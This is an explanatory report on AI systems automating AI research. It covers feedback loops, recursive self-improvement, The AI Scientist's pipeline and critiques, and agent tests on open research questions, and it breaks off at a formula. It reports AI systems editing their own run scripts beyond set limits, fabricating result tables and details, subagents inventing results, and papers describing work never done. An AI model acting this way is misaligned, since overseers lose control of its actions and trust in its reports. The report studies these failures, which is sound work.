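# AI that automates automation: machine-run AI research, self-building production and the evidence so far

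## What automating automation means, and the feedback loops it could set off

Automation means having a machine or program do a task that a person did before. A robot that welds car doors is a typical example. People still do most of the work of automating, such as designing the robot, programming its arm, building the fixture that holds the door, and redoing much of this when the factory switches to a new car.

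Recursive automation is the automation of automating work itself, so that each round makes the next cheaper or faster. A welding robot makes car doors cheaper, but cheaper doors don't make the next robot cheaper. A system that does the automating would read the drawing of a door, lay out the welding station, program the robot, measure the finished welds and correct the program. Because such a system designs and programs robots, it makes the next robot cheaper, and if part of its work goes into systems of its own kind, it makes those cheaper too.

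Artificial intelligence is a natural place for this to happen because an AI model is software, and much of the work of making one is writing and testing other software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give reasons to expect that AI research will be automated before most other work. It is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, a company that automates it gains an edge over its rivals, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. The co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research.

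The *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, defines "AI R&D automation" as the growing delegation of AI research and development to AI systems. A plainer term is "AI research automation". According to AISI, AI agents (language models that use tools and work through long series of actions) now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI is concerned that dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can measure them or prepare safeguards, and that each generation of AI shapes the next more strongly as AI does more of the work. It considers the extent and speed of these developments uncertain and sees reasons for both a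 slowdown and a speed-up.

### The steps of AI development

There is no agreed list of the tasks that would have to become automatic. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, starts from the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and collect data.

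Suppose, for example, that a team wonders whether a model learns faster when its training examples go from easy to hard. The first task is choosing that question over a hundred others. The team then proposes ways to tell easy examples from hard ones, writes the code, and runs the experiment on small models, because experiments on large ones cost too much. Next it judges whether any gain is real, luck, or the product of a bug. If the gain holds up, the team includes the change in the training of a large model, which can take three months or more. Finally the company deploys the model to its customers and, often earlier, to its own researchers. The internal deployment matters because researchers can then use the model in the same process that produced it.

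The degree of AI involvement can vary from step to step. A step is assisted if a person does it with some help from AI. It is human-directed if AI does it but a person sets the task and checks the outcome. It is autonomous if AI does it and no person sets the task or approves the outcome.

| Step | Assisted | Human-directed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | A person chooses, with a summary of earlier work from AI | AI ranks questions under a goal that a person set | AI sets the research programme |
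| Proposing ideas | AI criticises a person's ideas | AI drafts ideas and a person picks | AI drafts and picks |
| Writing code | AI completes lines and finds bugs | AI writes the program from a description and a person reviews it | AI writes, tests and adopts the code |
| Running experiments | AI watches for crashes | AI starts and repairs runs within a fixed budget | AI decides what to run and how much computing power it gets |
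| Judging results | AI draws the charts | AI writes the analysis and a person decides whether it holds | AI decides what the results mean and what to do next |
| Training | AI helps to prepare data | AI carries out a plan that a person approved | AI plans the training and changes it on the way |
| Deploying | AI drafts the test reports | AI runs the tests and a person approves the release | AI releases the new model, also to the systems that do the research |

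Toner and colleagues chose not to draw a sharp line between helping researchers and replacing them, because real workflows mix the two. That is a fair description of how people work, but readers need the distinction to interpret published percentages. On the day of the primer, AISI also published a letter to the prime minister with figures from Anthropic. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, AI had a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research work, it did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, and the company had recorded no fully autonomous process for developing new models. The share of research counted as automated at one company, at nearly the same time, can therefore be more than 90%, 26% or zero, depending on the definition. Much of the data in the letter also comes from the developers' own internal assessments.

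The steps also differ in difficulty. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks from engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and then ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. Full automation would have to include strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) for ideas or for strategy, and they warn that data on these may stay scarce until shortly before full automation. Some systems already go through the whole sequence at small scale. The AI Scientist, from 2024, went from an idea to a written paper, but completing each step once on a small problem is far easier than running a company's research.

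### From research to factories

In rough outline, the scenario begins with AI helping with single steps of AI research, mostly coding. Then it does most of the steps, at first under human direction and later perhaps without it. The more capable AI that results works on better computer chips. Finally, AI uses robots to take over the physical labour of building chip factories, and then other kinds of factories.

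Speed is the reason for this order. A company can put an improved model to work on its research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues point out, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The stages can overlap, since engineers can use AI to design a chip while humans are still doing AI research.

Each stage could close a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its start. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe one loop for software and two for chips in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note they call rough.

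In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, training data and ways for a finished model to use computing power. The improved model then looks for the next improvement. This loop needs no new hardware.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. That work produces better chips, which can run more AI or more capable AI.

In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them, and the additional chips run more AI.

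There is also a wider industrial loop, in which robots and factories make more robots and factories of every kind. Davidson and colleagues note that their reasoning about chip production is the same argument economists give for expecting growth to accelerate once machines do all the labour.

Loops like these already exist. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which have long powered better tools for designing chips as they improved. But people did most of the work in between, and doubling a chip's speed does not double the supply of engineers. If AI does that work, better AI also means more and better researchers, which would be new. Even then, the loop might not speed up. Davidson and colleagues call progress accelerating only if each advance in capability takes less time than the one before. A loop can also run at a constant pace or fade away, depending on whether the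 gains from each round outgrow the difficulty of the next.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea is much older than the systems. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician and early computer scientist who had worked with Alan Turing, published the essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

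Good's short argument assumes a lot. He began with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so his reasoning does not cover the long period in which AI surpasses researchers at some tasks and fails at others, which is the period the evidence of 2026 comes from. He treated design as a matter of thinking alone, as if a capable enough thinker would not have to wait for experiments or factories. He also assumed that machines would get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements became harder to find.

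Present-day believers in the possibility concede that these difficulties are real. Chan and colleagues list the frictions: easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power and training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes, such as a long training run, take time. They think AI could overcome all of this, but they describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and partly indirect. Tom Davidson, who wrote the note on the loops, also co-authored their paper, so the two papers should not count as independent support for each other.

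### Two meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Writers use "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, in two rather different senses. Some mean any process in which AI helps to make better AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, used it this way when he credited self-improvement with the recent leap in Google's Gemini models. He also said that Google would keep human oversight of the process, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026).

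Others, including AISI, reserve the term for full automation, where the process needs no human intervention. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also used it in this strict sense when he told a parliamentary committee about systems that could build themselves without human control, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The line between ordinary AI development and true RSI is not obvious, and Jackson examines where it falls in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, for the Institute for Security and Technology.

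Because people use the term RSI in both senses, one executive can announce that it is under way and another can deny that it has happened, even though they may agree on every fact. Separate names are clearer. AI research automation means that AI systems do any share of the work people do to make new AI systems. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems develop more capable successors, which do the same in turn, and in the strict sense they do so without human work. By these definitions, Kavukcuoglu described AI research automation with a feedback loop, and strict RSI remains a forecast.

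### Three claims that need different evidence

Much talk of AI that builds AI runs three claims together.

One claim is that AI does much of the work of AI research. Records can in principle settle this by showing what share of the code AI wrote, how large the tasks were that researchers handed over, and how often a person had to step in. The main problem is that the companies keep these records.

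Another claim is that this automation has made AI progress faster. Showing this requires the rate of progress before and after, and a reason to credit the difference to AI rather than to bigger budgets, more chips or more staff. A high share of AI-written code is not such a reason. If coding takes up half the time of a research project and AI cuts coding time by 90%, the project takes 55% as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would be the bottleneck, the slow step that limits the whole project.

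Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Toner and colleagues base one of their possible futures on it. In that future, AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still have to think up new research programmes, so AI research moves at a manageable pace. In another, people keep discovering that progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress could still speed up a lot in either case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has estimated that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, though with wide uncertainty.

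The boldest claim is that the loop sustains itself, with each generation of AI contributing enough to the next for progress to continue at the same pace or accelerate without ever-increasing human effort. A past speed-up is only weak evidence for this, because AI might double the pace of research once, and the pace might then level off or fall as discoveries get harder. The claim depends on how much additional progress each round of improvement produces in the next. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close.

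New data may not resolve the disagreement either. Toner and colleagues imagine an exchange in which someone who expects rapid progress points to the growing share of tasks that AI can do, and argues that these will speed up the automation of the rest. Someone who expects slow progress answers that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify and grade, so fast progress on them only means that researchers will reach the next obstacle sooner.

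## The AI Scientist, from research idea to written paper

The AI Scientist is a program that takes a small machine-learning experiment, proposes a change to it, tests the change and writes a paper about the result. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) presented it in *The AI Scientist* as the first system to cover the whole process from idea to manuscript. They worked at Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, and at the universities of Oxford and British Columbia.

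The team built The AI Scientist as agent software, meaning prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model that another company had already trained. Earlier programs had automated single parts of machine-learning research, mostly by searching for better settings or network designs within a range that people had set in advance. A language model that writes code is not limited to such a range, because it can try anything it can program.

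### The stages

A person first writes a template with working code that trains a small model within minutes (for example, a language model trained on the works of Shakespeare), code that draws basic charts, and an empty paper in conference format. The person also adds one or two simple ideas as examples, such as changing the size of the training steps. The template sets the data, the basic method and usually the measure of success in advance. The system can only work on topics for which somebody has written a template.

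The language model then receives the template and an archive of earlier ideas, and is told to propose something new. For each idea, it writes a description and a plan for experiments, and scores its own idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. After a few rounds of revision, the model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards ideas that look too similar to existing work. Lu and colleagues found that the scores tend to be too high. Different runs, and even different models, also often produced very similar ideas.

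In the experiment stage, the idea and the template go to Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on a language model. Aider lists the experiments to run, edits the code and starts the first one. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider gets the error message and tries up to four times to fix the code. After each experiment, it writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal and revises the plan for the next one. It can run up to five experiments. Finally, it produces the charts and writes a note on what each contains, because the 2024 system could not view images.

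Many ideas fail here because Aider never gets the code to work. It is worse when the code runs but does not implement the idea, because the output then looks like a normal result. Lu and colleagues advise people to check the code by hand before trusting any numbers. Five experiments are also often too few for a fair comparison. For instance, a modified network may beat the original only because it is larger. A few of the language-modelling ideas scored well because the code let the model see text it was supposed to predict. The system also sometimes altered its own run scripts instead of keeping to the limits the researchers had set.

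In the writing stage, Aider turns the notes and charts into a paper, section by section. It searches for related work in up to 20 rounds, then revises the draft to remove repetition and fixes any errors that prevent the file from compiling into a PDF. The system's typical fault at this stage is making things up. An early version of the prompt required ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. When the system had not run any, it sometimes made up an entire table of results. Lu and colleagues mostly fixed this by instructing it to report only results it had observed, but it still frequently made up details such as the hardware used.

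The last stage is an automated review. A program based on OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the paper's text and follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It returns scores, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision to accept or reject. One review costs 25 to 50 cents. In the full design, the finished paper and its review go into the archive, where later ideas can build on them.

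### How good the automated reviewer is

Lu and colleagues used the automated reviewer to grade hundreds of generated papers, so much of their evidence depends on its accuracy. They tested it on 500 papers that people had submitted to the 2022 edition of ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its decisions. They emphasize balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected. The reviewer scored 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

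The human figure, 66%, comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees separately judged the same papers. "Near-human" therefore means the program predicts a conference's decisions about as well as a second committee would, and two committees often disagree. The program rejected a smaller share of the good papers than the human committee (39% against 52%) but accepted a larger share of the bad ones (31% against 17%).

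Even this is approximate, partly because the human and automated figures come from different conferences. Some of the 2022 papers may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, though Lu and colleagues found no sign that it had memorised the reviews. Finally, they had only the final, corrected versions of accepted papers but the original submissions of rejected ones, which could make the two groups easier to tell apart.

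### What the 2024 system produced

The researchers wrote templates for three areas. The first was diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, here generating simple two-dimensional patterns of points. The second was small language models that predict text one character at a time. The third was grokking, a poorly understood effect in which a network suddenly starts to solve new problems long after it has learned its training examples.

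The researchers ran every template with four language models. A run of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The table totals the results across the three areas. The scores come from the automated reviewer, on a scale where the average accepted NeurIPS paper gets about 6.

| Language model | Ideas | Passed novelty check | Completed experiments | Finished papers | Average score, lowest and highest area | Approximate cost |
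|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | 3.44–4.05 | $750 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | 2.92–3.70 | $900 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | 3.13–3.32 | $30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | 2.00–2.31 | $360 |

In total, 616 ideas led to 290 papers. GPT-4o failed to turn about a third of its completed experiments into papers, largely because it had trouble with LaTeX, the typesetting language of the template. Lu and colleagues put the cost at $10 to $15 per paper, but their totals work out at about $9 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, $20 for GPT-4o and 33 cents for DeepSeek Coder. Language model fees made up nearly all of the cost because the experiments were tiny.

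Most of the papers were well below conference standard, even by the automated reviewer's scores. The best score in any of the twelve runs was a 6, and the ten papers the team chose to discuss scored between 3 and 5. Lu and colleagues state that the system can produce papers above the acceptance threshold of a top conference, but this claim is based on the automated reviewer's scores for a handful of the best papers, with no human committee involved.

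### One paper through the pipeline

The team's main example is the paper "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", from a run with Claude Sonnet 3.5 on diffusion models. It proposes splitting the denoising network into two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for local detail, with a learned weight that shifts the balance between them as the noise disappears. The model rated this idea 9 for interest, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty, and the literature search found nothing too similar.

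Aider programmed the two branches, adjusted the weighting after disappointing early results, and added a new kind of chart to show how the weights change. On a dinosaur-shaped set of points, the gap between the generated and real data, measured as KL divergence, fell 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. The system wrote up the work in an 11-page paper. Lu and colleagues checked the main numbers against the experiment logs and found that they matched.

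They also found a number of errors:

- The local branch was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input. The code enlarged the input from two numbers to four and then used only the first two, so the enlargement had practically no effect.
- The paper named the wrong chips (V100s, when the machine had H100s) and guessed the version of the software.
- On another dataset the gap grew from 0.090 to 0.093. The paper called this a 3.3% improvement.
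- The paper reported every intermediate experiment, referred to some results by labels from the log such as "Run 2", and had only nine references.

More seriously, the paper may be wrong about why the method works. Nothing in the design makes one branch handle shape and the other detail. Lu and colleagues suspect that the network behaved like a mixture of experts, a common design in which parts of a network learn to specialise. They would have told a junior colleague to investigate that next. The automated reviewer criticised the simple datasets, the thin theory and the extra computation, gave the paper a 5 and rejected it. It asked for more detail about the enlargement step but did not find the bug.

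Lu and colleagues compare the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently without fully understanding why it works. They recommend treating its papers as hints of ideas that may be worth pursuing, and advise against taking the scientific content at face value.

### An independent test

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, installed the system themselves and tried it in a new field, recommender systems, which are programs that suggest films or products. They asked it for ways to make these programs use less energy. They had expected to start from a prompt alone and were surprised at how much of a template they had to write. A third-year bachelor's student did most of the work.

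The novelty check rated all twelve ideas as novel, including the ten the system generated and the two the researchers had supplied as examples. One of the ten was micro-batching, an established way of training on small groups of examples. One of the supplied ideas was "e-fold cross-validation", a method that Beel and Baumgart had recently published. Their papers used that exact name and were in the database the system searched, but the generated paper on the method did not cite them. Beel and colleagues attribute the check's failure to simple keyword matching.

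Five of the twelve experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors. In the developers' own runs, a similar share of the ideas that passed the novelty check never completed their experiments (43% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 49% with GPT-4o). The other seven experiments ran but were often unsound. In the e-fold study, the code was meant to try several values of a setting but kept it at 2, and it never reran the method it was comparing against. Another paper described its algorithm as energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up. Four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and the typical paper had five references, most of them old.

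The automated reviewer also did badly. It rejected all seven generated papers but missed their worst faults. Beel and colleagues also gave it ten papers written by people, half of which human reviewers had accepted. It rejected nine and accepted one that the human reviewers had rejected. Ten papers are too few to overturn the result of a test on 500, but they suggest that the 65% figure may not hold for other sets of papers.

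Still, Beel and colleagues were impressed by how little money and time the papers took. Each one took about $6 in fees and three and a half hours of human work, including work on the template. They liken the quality to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, and estimate that a student would need 20 to 40 hours to produce something similar.

Their test was also limited, as it used one small dataset, one template, and GPT-4o instead of the model that had performed best for the developers. A repeat from Beel's research group, *AI Scientist in Practice* (2025), had similar results. Three of eight experiments failed, and the system again classified well-known methods as novel. The developers do not seem to have published a direct reply, and their later journal article does not cite the test. But they had already acknowledged many of the same faults in their original paper,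 and they removed the template in the next version.

### Version 2 and the workshop paper

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe a successor that starts from a broad topic and writes its first program itself. It searches the literature while forming ideas, instead of only checking them afterwards, and can download public datasets.

The biggest change in version 2 is how it experiments. In the first version, each change to the code built on the last one. Version 2 uses a tree search, which explores several lines of work in parallel. For each attempt, the language model writes a plan and a program, and the system runs the program immediately. If the program crashes, the system marks the attempt as buggy and saves the error message. If it runs, a second model that can read images inspects the charts, and the attempt is also marked as buggy if a chart is misleading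 or unlabelled.

The system then picks several attempts to continue from. Each pick has a fixed probability of being a buggy attempt, which the system tries to repair. Otherwise, it picks a working attempt to improve, using a language model to judge which looks most promising. Every new attempt becomes a branch of the tree.

The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, and running the main experiments and then ablation studies. The best attempt from each stage is the starting point for the next. At the end of each stage, the system repeats the best experiment with different random starting values to see how much the result varies by chance.

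To test version 2 on human reviewers, the team submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative results and unexpected findings in deep learning. The organisers and the conference leadership had agreed to the experiment. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the acceptance threshold. The other two scored below the threshold. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as arranged beforehand, because researchers had not yet agreed on how to treat papers written by AI.

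That paper tested whether a network learns to combine known parts in new ways if its training penalises large changes in its internal representation from one step to the next. It found no significant benefit and sometimes harm. The developers inspected the code and found that about 57% of the test examples overlapped with the training data, which makes the results unreliable. The text also didn't make clear that the penalty applied to the input embeddings. One of the two published reviews describes it as acting on the hidden states, a misreading the developers had worried about. The other reviewer gave a confidence rating that means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

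Overlap between training and test data may be a wider problem in similar systems. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a researcher reports signs that such systems use test data during training and choose unsuitable benchmarks. The researcher also lists misusing metrics and selecting favourable results after the fact as risks.

People also made selections in the workshop test. Version 2 generated about 40 ideas in two batches, and the team changed the prompt between them to get more practical topics. The researchers chose three ideas, had the system carry out each one several times, and submitted the best paper for each. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to see whether the system could get at least one paper through review, and did not measure how often it would succeed.

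The paper was accepted at an ICLR workshop, though press reports have called this an acceptance at ICLR. Workshops take short papers on preliminary work, and this one accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. At that rate, about two of three ordinary submissions would be accepted on average. The system had one of three accepted, which is, if anything, below average, although three papers are too few to say much. The workshop's topic, negative results, may also have helped, since the system's ideas often don't work. The team's own reviewers concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

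### The journal version

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March, brings together both versions of the AI Scientist. People wrote this article, and the system's own best result is still the 2025 workshop paper. The article adds a new automated reviewer, measurements of how the papers improve with better models and more computing power, and more detail about the human selection.

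The new reviewer combines five separate reviews into one decision. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, which may have been in its underlying model's training data. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in that data, it was 66%, the same as the human committee. Memorisation therefore explains at most a small part of the reviewer's accuracy.

Despite their equal scores, the program and the human committee made very different errors. On the 2025 papers, the program would have accepted 52% of those that the conference rejected, while the human committee accepted 17% of those that the other committee rejected. The program turned away 17% of the accepted papers, and the humans 52%. The program is therefore more lenient than the human committee, which matters because its main job is to grade papers written by an AI.

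Lu and colleagues used this reviewer to grade papers that the system produced with over a dozen configurations of language models, from GPT-4 to models from 2025. Papers produced with newer models tended to score higher, and the model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Scores also rose when the system ran more experiments per paper. With the newest models, the average paper came close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

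The researchers expect scores to keep rising as models improve. The rise so far probably reflects a real gain, since coding errors were a main cause of failure and newer models code better. But an AI reviewer that does not rerun the experiments gave all the scores, so more polished writing could account for some of the rise. Tests in which people judge newer agents' work on open research questions are better evidence of whether the research itself is improving.

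The article also gives more detail on what people did in the workshop test. They filtered the output at each stage, partly by checking whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without the filtering, but among many others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to find them. The system had been weakest from the start at deciding whether a result can be trusted, and people did a good part of that work in this test.

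### Half of a feedback loop

The AI Scientist does research on machine learning, so its discoveries could in principle improve systems like itself. In 2024, Lu and colleagues proposed that it could do research on its own code, and hoped to use it to produce self-improving AI. The AI coding assistant Aider had already written significant portions of the project's code. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, imagines communities of AI agents in which each discovery builds on earlier ones (University of British Columbia, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, 2026).

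The papers generated in the published experiments dealt with dinosaur-shaped point patterns, small text predictors and modular arithmetic, and nobody used their findings to train a better Claude or GPT. To save time in the 2024 runs, the team also partly switched off the small feedback loop inside the program. The system generated its ideas without waiting for reviews of the finished papers, so those ideas could not build on the reviewed results.

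The AI Scientist improved between 2024 and 2026 for two reasons, both from outside the system: its developers redesigned it, and AI companies released stronger models to run it on. Sakana AI gives the same two causes in its own account of the project.

The rise in scores with newer models is some evidence that better AI produces better research, which is one half of the software loop. The AI Scientist provides no evidence for the other half, that the research produces better AI. Experiments in which agents edit their own code or speed up the training of the models they run on are more relevant to that half.

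## How AI agents do on open research questions

Much research has no score, so it is hard to measure whether newer agents do it better than The AI Scientist. A computer can test whether an agent has made a training program faster by timing the new version against the old one. But if the question is whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits, someone has to decide which experiments would answer it, whether the answer is right, and whether it matters. Agents do far better on tasks with a score, so the choice of test largely determines how close AI research seems to automation.

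### Benchmarks and peer review

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier tests covered tasks that a program can grade. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. MLE-bench uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate published AI research. Agents have since beaten human experts on several scored tasks outside these benchmarks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. They also reproduce published studies far better than they did two years ago. *MLR-Bench* (2025) was designed to cover open-ended research, with 201 tasks, but it used a language model as the judge.

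Another option is to submit AI-written papers to a conference, as the developers of The AI Scientist did. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, partly because review committees often disagree. A developer can also submit many papers cheaply and announce only the acceptances.

### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team is at Princeton University, developed what they call shadow evaluations. They give an agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

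The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a group that includes AISI researchers, is about the personas of language models, their stable patterns of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether a persona consists of traits that can be measured and adjusted separately by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other, from a group that includes a University of Toronto researcher, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a detector that warns when such a model has become less accurate on new data, without access to the correct answers for that data.

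Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each had five days, which the team later extended to six. Each also had $3,000 for model use, credits for graphics processors (GPUs), its own virtual computer and open access to the web. It could start subagents to work on parts of the task, and could have its drafts reviewed by a subagent and three outside AI reviewing tools. Apart from extending the deadline, the team stepped in only to work around a bug in OpenClaw and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

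The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

### What the agents could do

The agents handled the engineering better than expected. Of eleven collaborators who had predicted specific problems, nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but none did. The agents repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their literature reviews impressed the graders, who found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The persona agent also found that training a model on the style of misbehaving text, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more broadly, a result its grader thought surprising.

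The agents were also fairly honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a test by exploiting it instead of doing the task. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Both agents also dropped attractive early claims when the experiments didn't support them.

### Where the research went wrong

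The agents first went wrong by dropping some ideas and settling on others too quickly. The persona agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring and comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when it saw some positive results from one of them. The detector agent tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly on artificial data, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model could not provide the advantage it had been looking for. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail.

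The persona agent picked its five main traits by hand, including "formal" and "cheerful". It measured each trait mostly by the share of words in the model's output that were on a list for that trait. But it had also trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the model could score well just by repeating that text's vocabulary.

AI reviewers pointed out many of these faults. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither went back to look for a new approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. It isn't clear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as good.

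Neither agent used half of its budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a full review.

### How much two cases can show

OpenClaw may have limited the model's performance, so the team repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which was better than the mostly artificial data used in the earlier run. But its experiments were still too small to settle the question, and it contributed nothing new. It also used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying different ideas and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. The poor planning therefore isn't specific to OpenClaw or Claude.

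Two questions are a very small sample. If an agent had an 80% chance of success on each question, and the attempts were independent, it would fail both only 4% of the time. With a 30% chance, it would fail both 49% of the time. The twelve collaborators' median prediction had been 30%. The two rejections are therefore good evidence against reliable success, but little evidence about whether agents succeed occasionally.

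The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. More importantly, no human researchers did the same task in the same six days. The test compares the agents with the standard of a top conference, which a person might also have failed to meet in that time.

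### Larger tests in autumn 2026

Kirgis and colleagues planned to test more papers and newer models, but no such follow-up seems to have appeared yet. The larger tests since then rely more on AI judges.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 936 AI agents published 936 studies in twelve weeks on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers. Most of the studies were about AI. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and experiments. The organisers found that 20% of the agents' papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of human papers.

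Two AI judges also compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human ones, without knowing which were which. The agents scored higher for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45), according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The rigour score deserves little trust, because a judge who reads only the text can miss a lot. In 156 checks of important criticisms, the organisers ran the code and examined the data, and the main conclusion changed in 77 of them, according to Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*. These were cases with serious criticism, so half is not the error rate for all 936 papers.

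Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested nine systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 15 open problems in physics, chemistry and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the requirements set by the scientists who supplied the problems, according to Inc. Russia. About 114 failed a scientific integrity check, most often because they described work the system had not done. Kirgis and colleagues observed much more honesty, though the different fields, instructions and judges could all contribute to the gap. GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on research quality only about two-thirds of the time. It had the most papers without integrity violations, 11 of its 15, but this result is hard to interpret because it judged its own work.

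*rTaste* (2026) tests an earlier step, the choice of a first experiment that needs few resources. About three in five of the experiments proposed by the four larger models were worthwhile, compared with about one in five for the two smaller models. Language models again audited the proposals. The agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them. This fits the shadow evaluations, in which agents started with reasonable ideas but later made poor decisions.

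### Anthropic's test with weak teachers and strong students

Agents have done much better when people gave them a number to improve. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, addresses a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem is that people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. To imitate that situation, the researchers had a small language model label training examples for a larger one. The goal was to find ways to make the larger model perform better than the small one.

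They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

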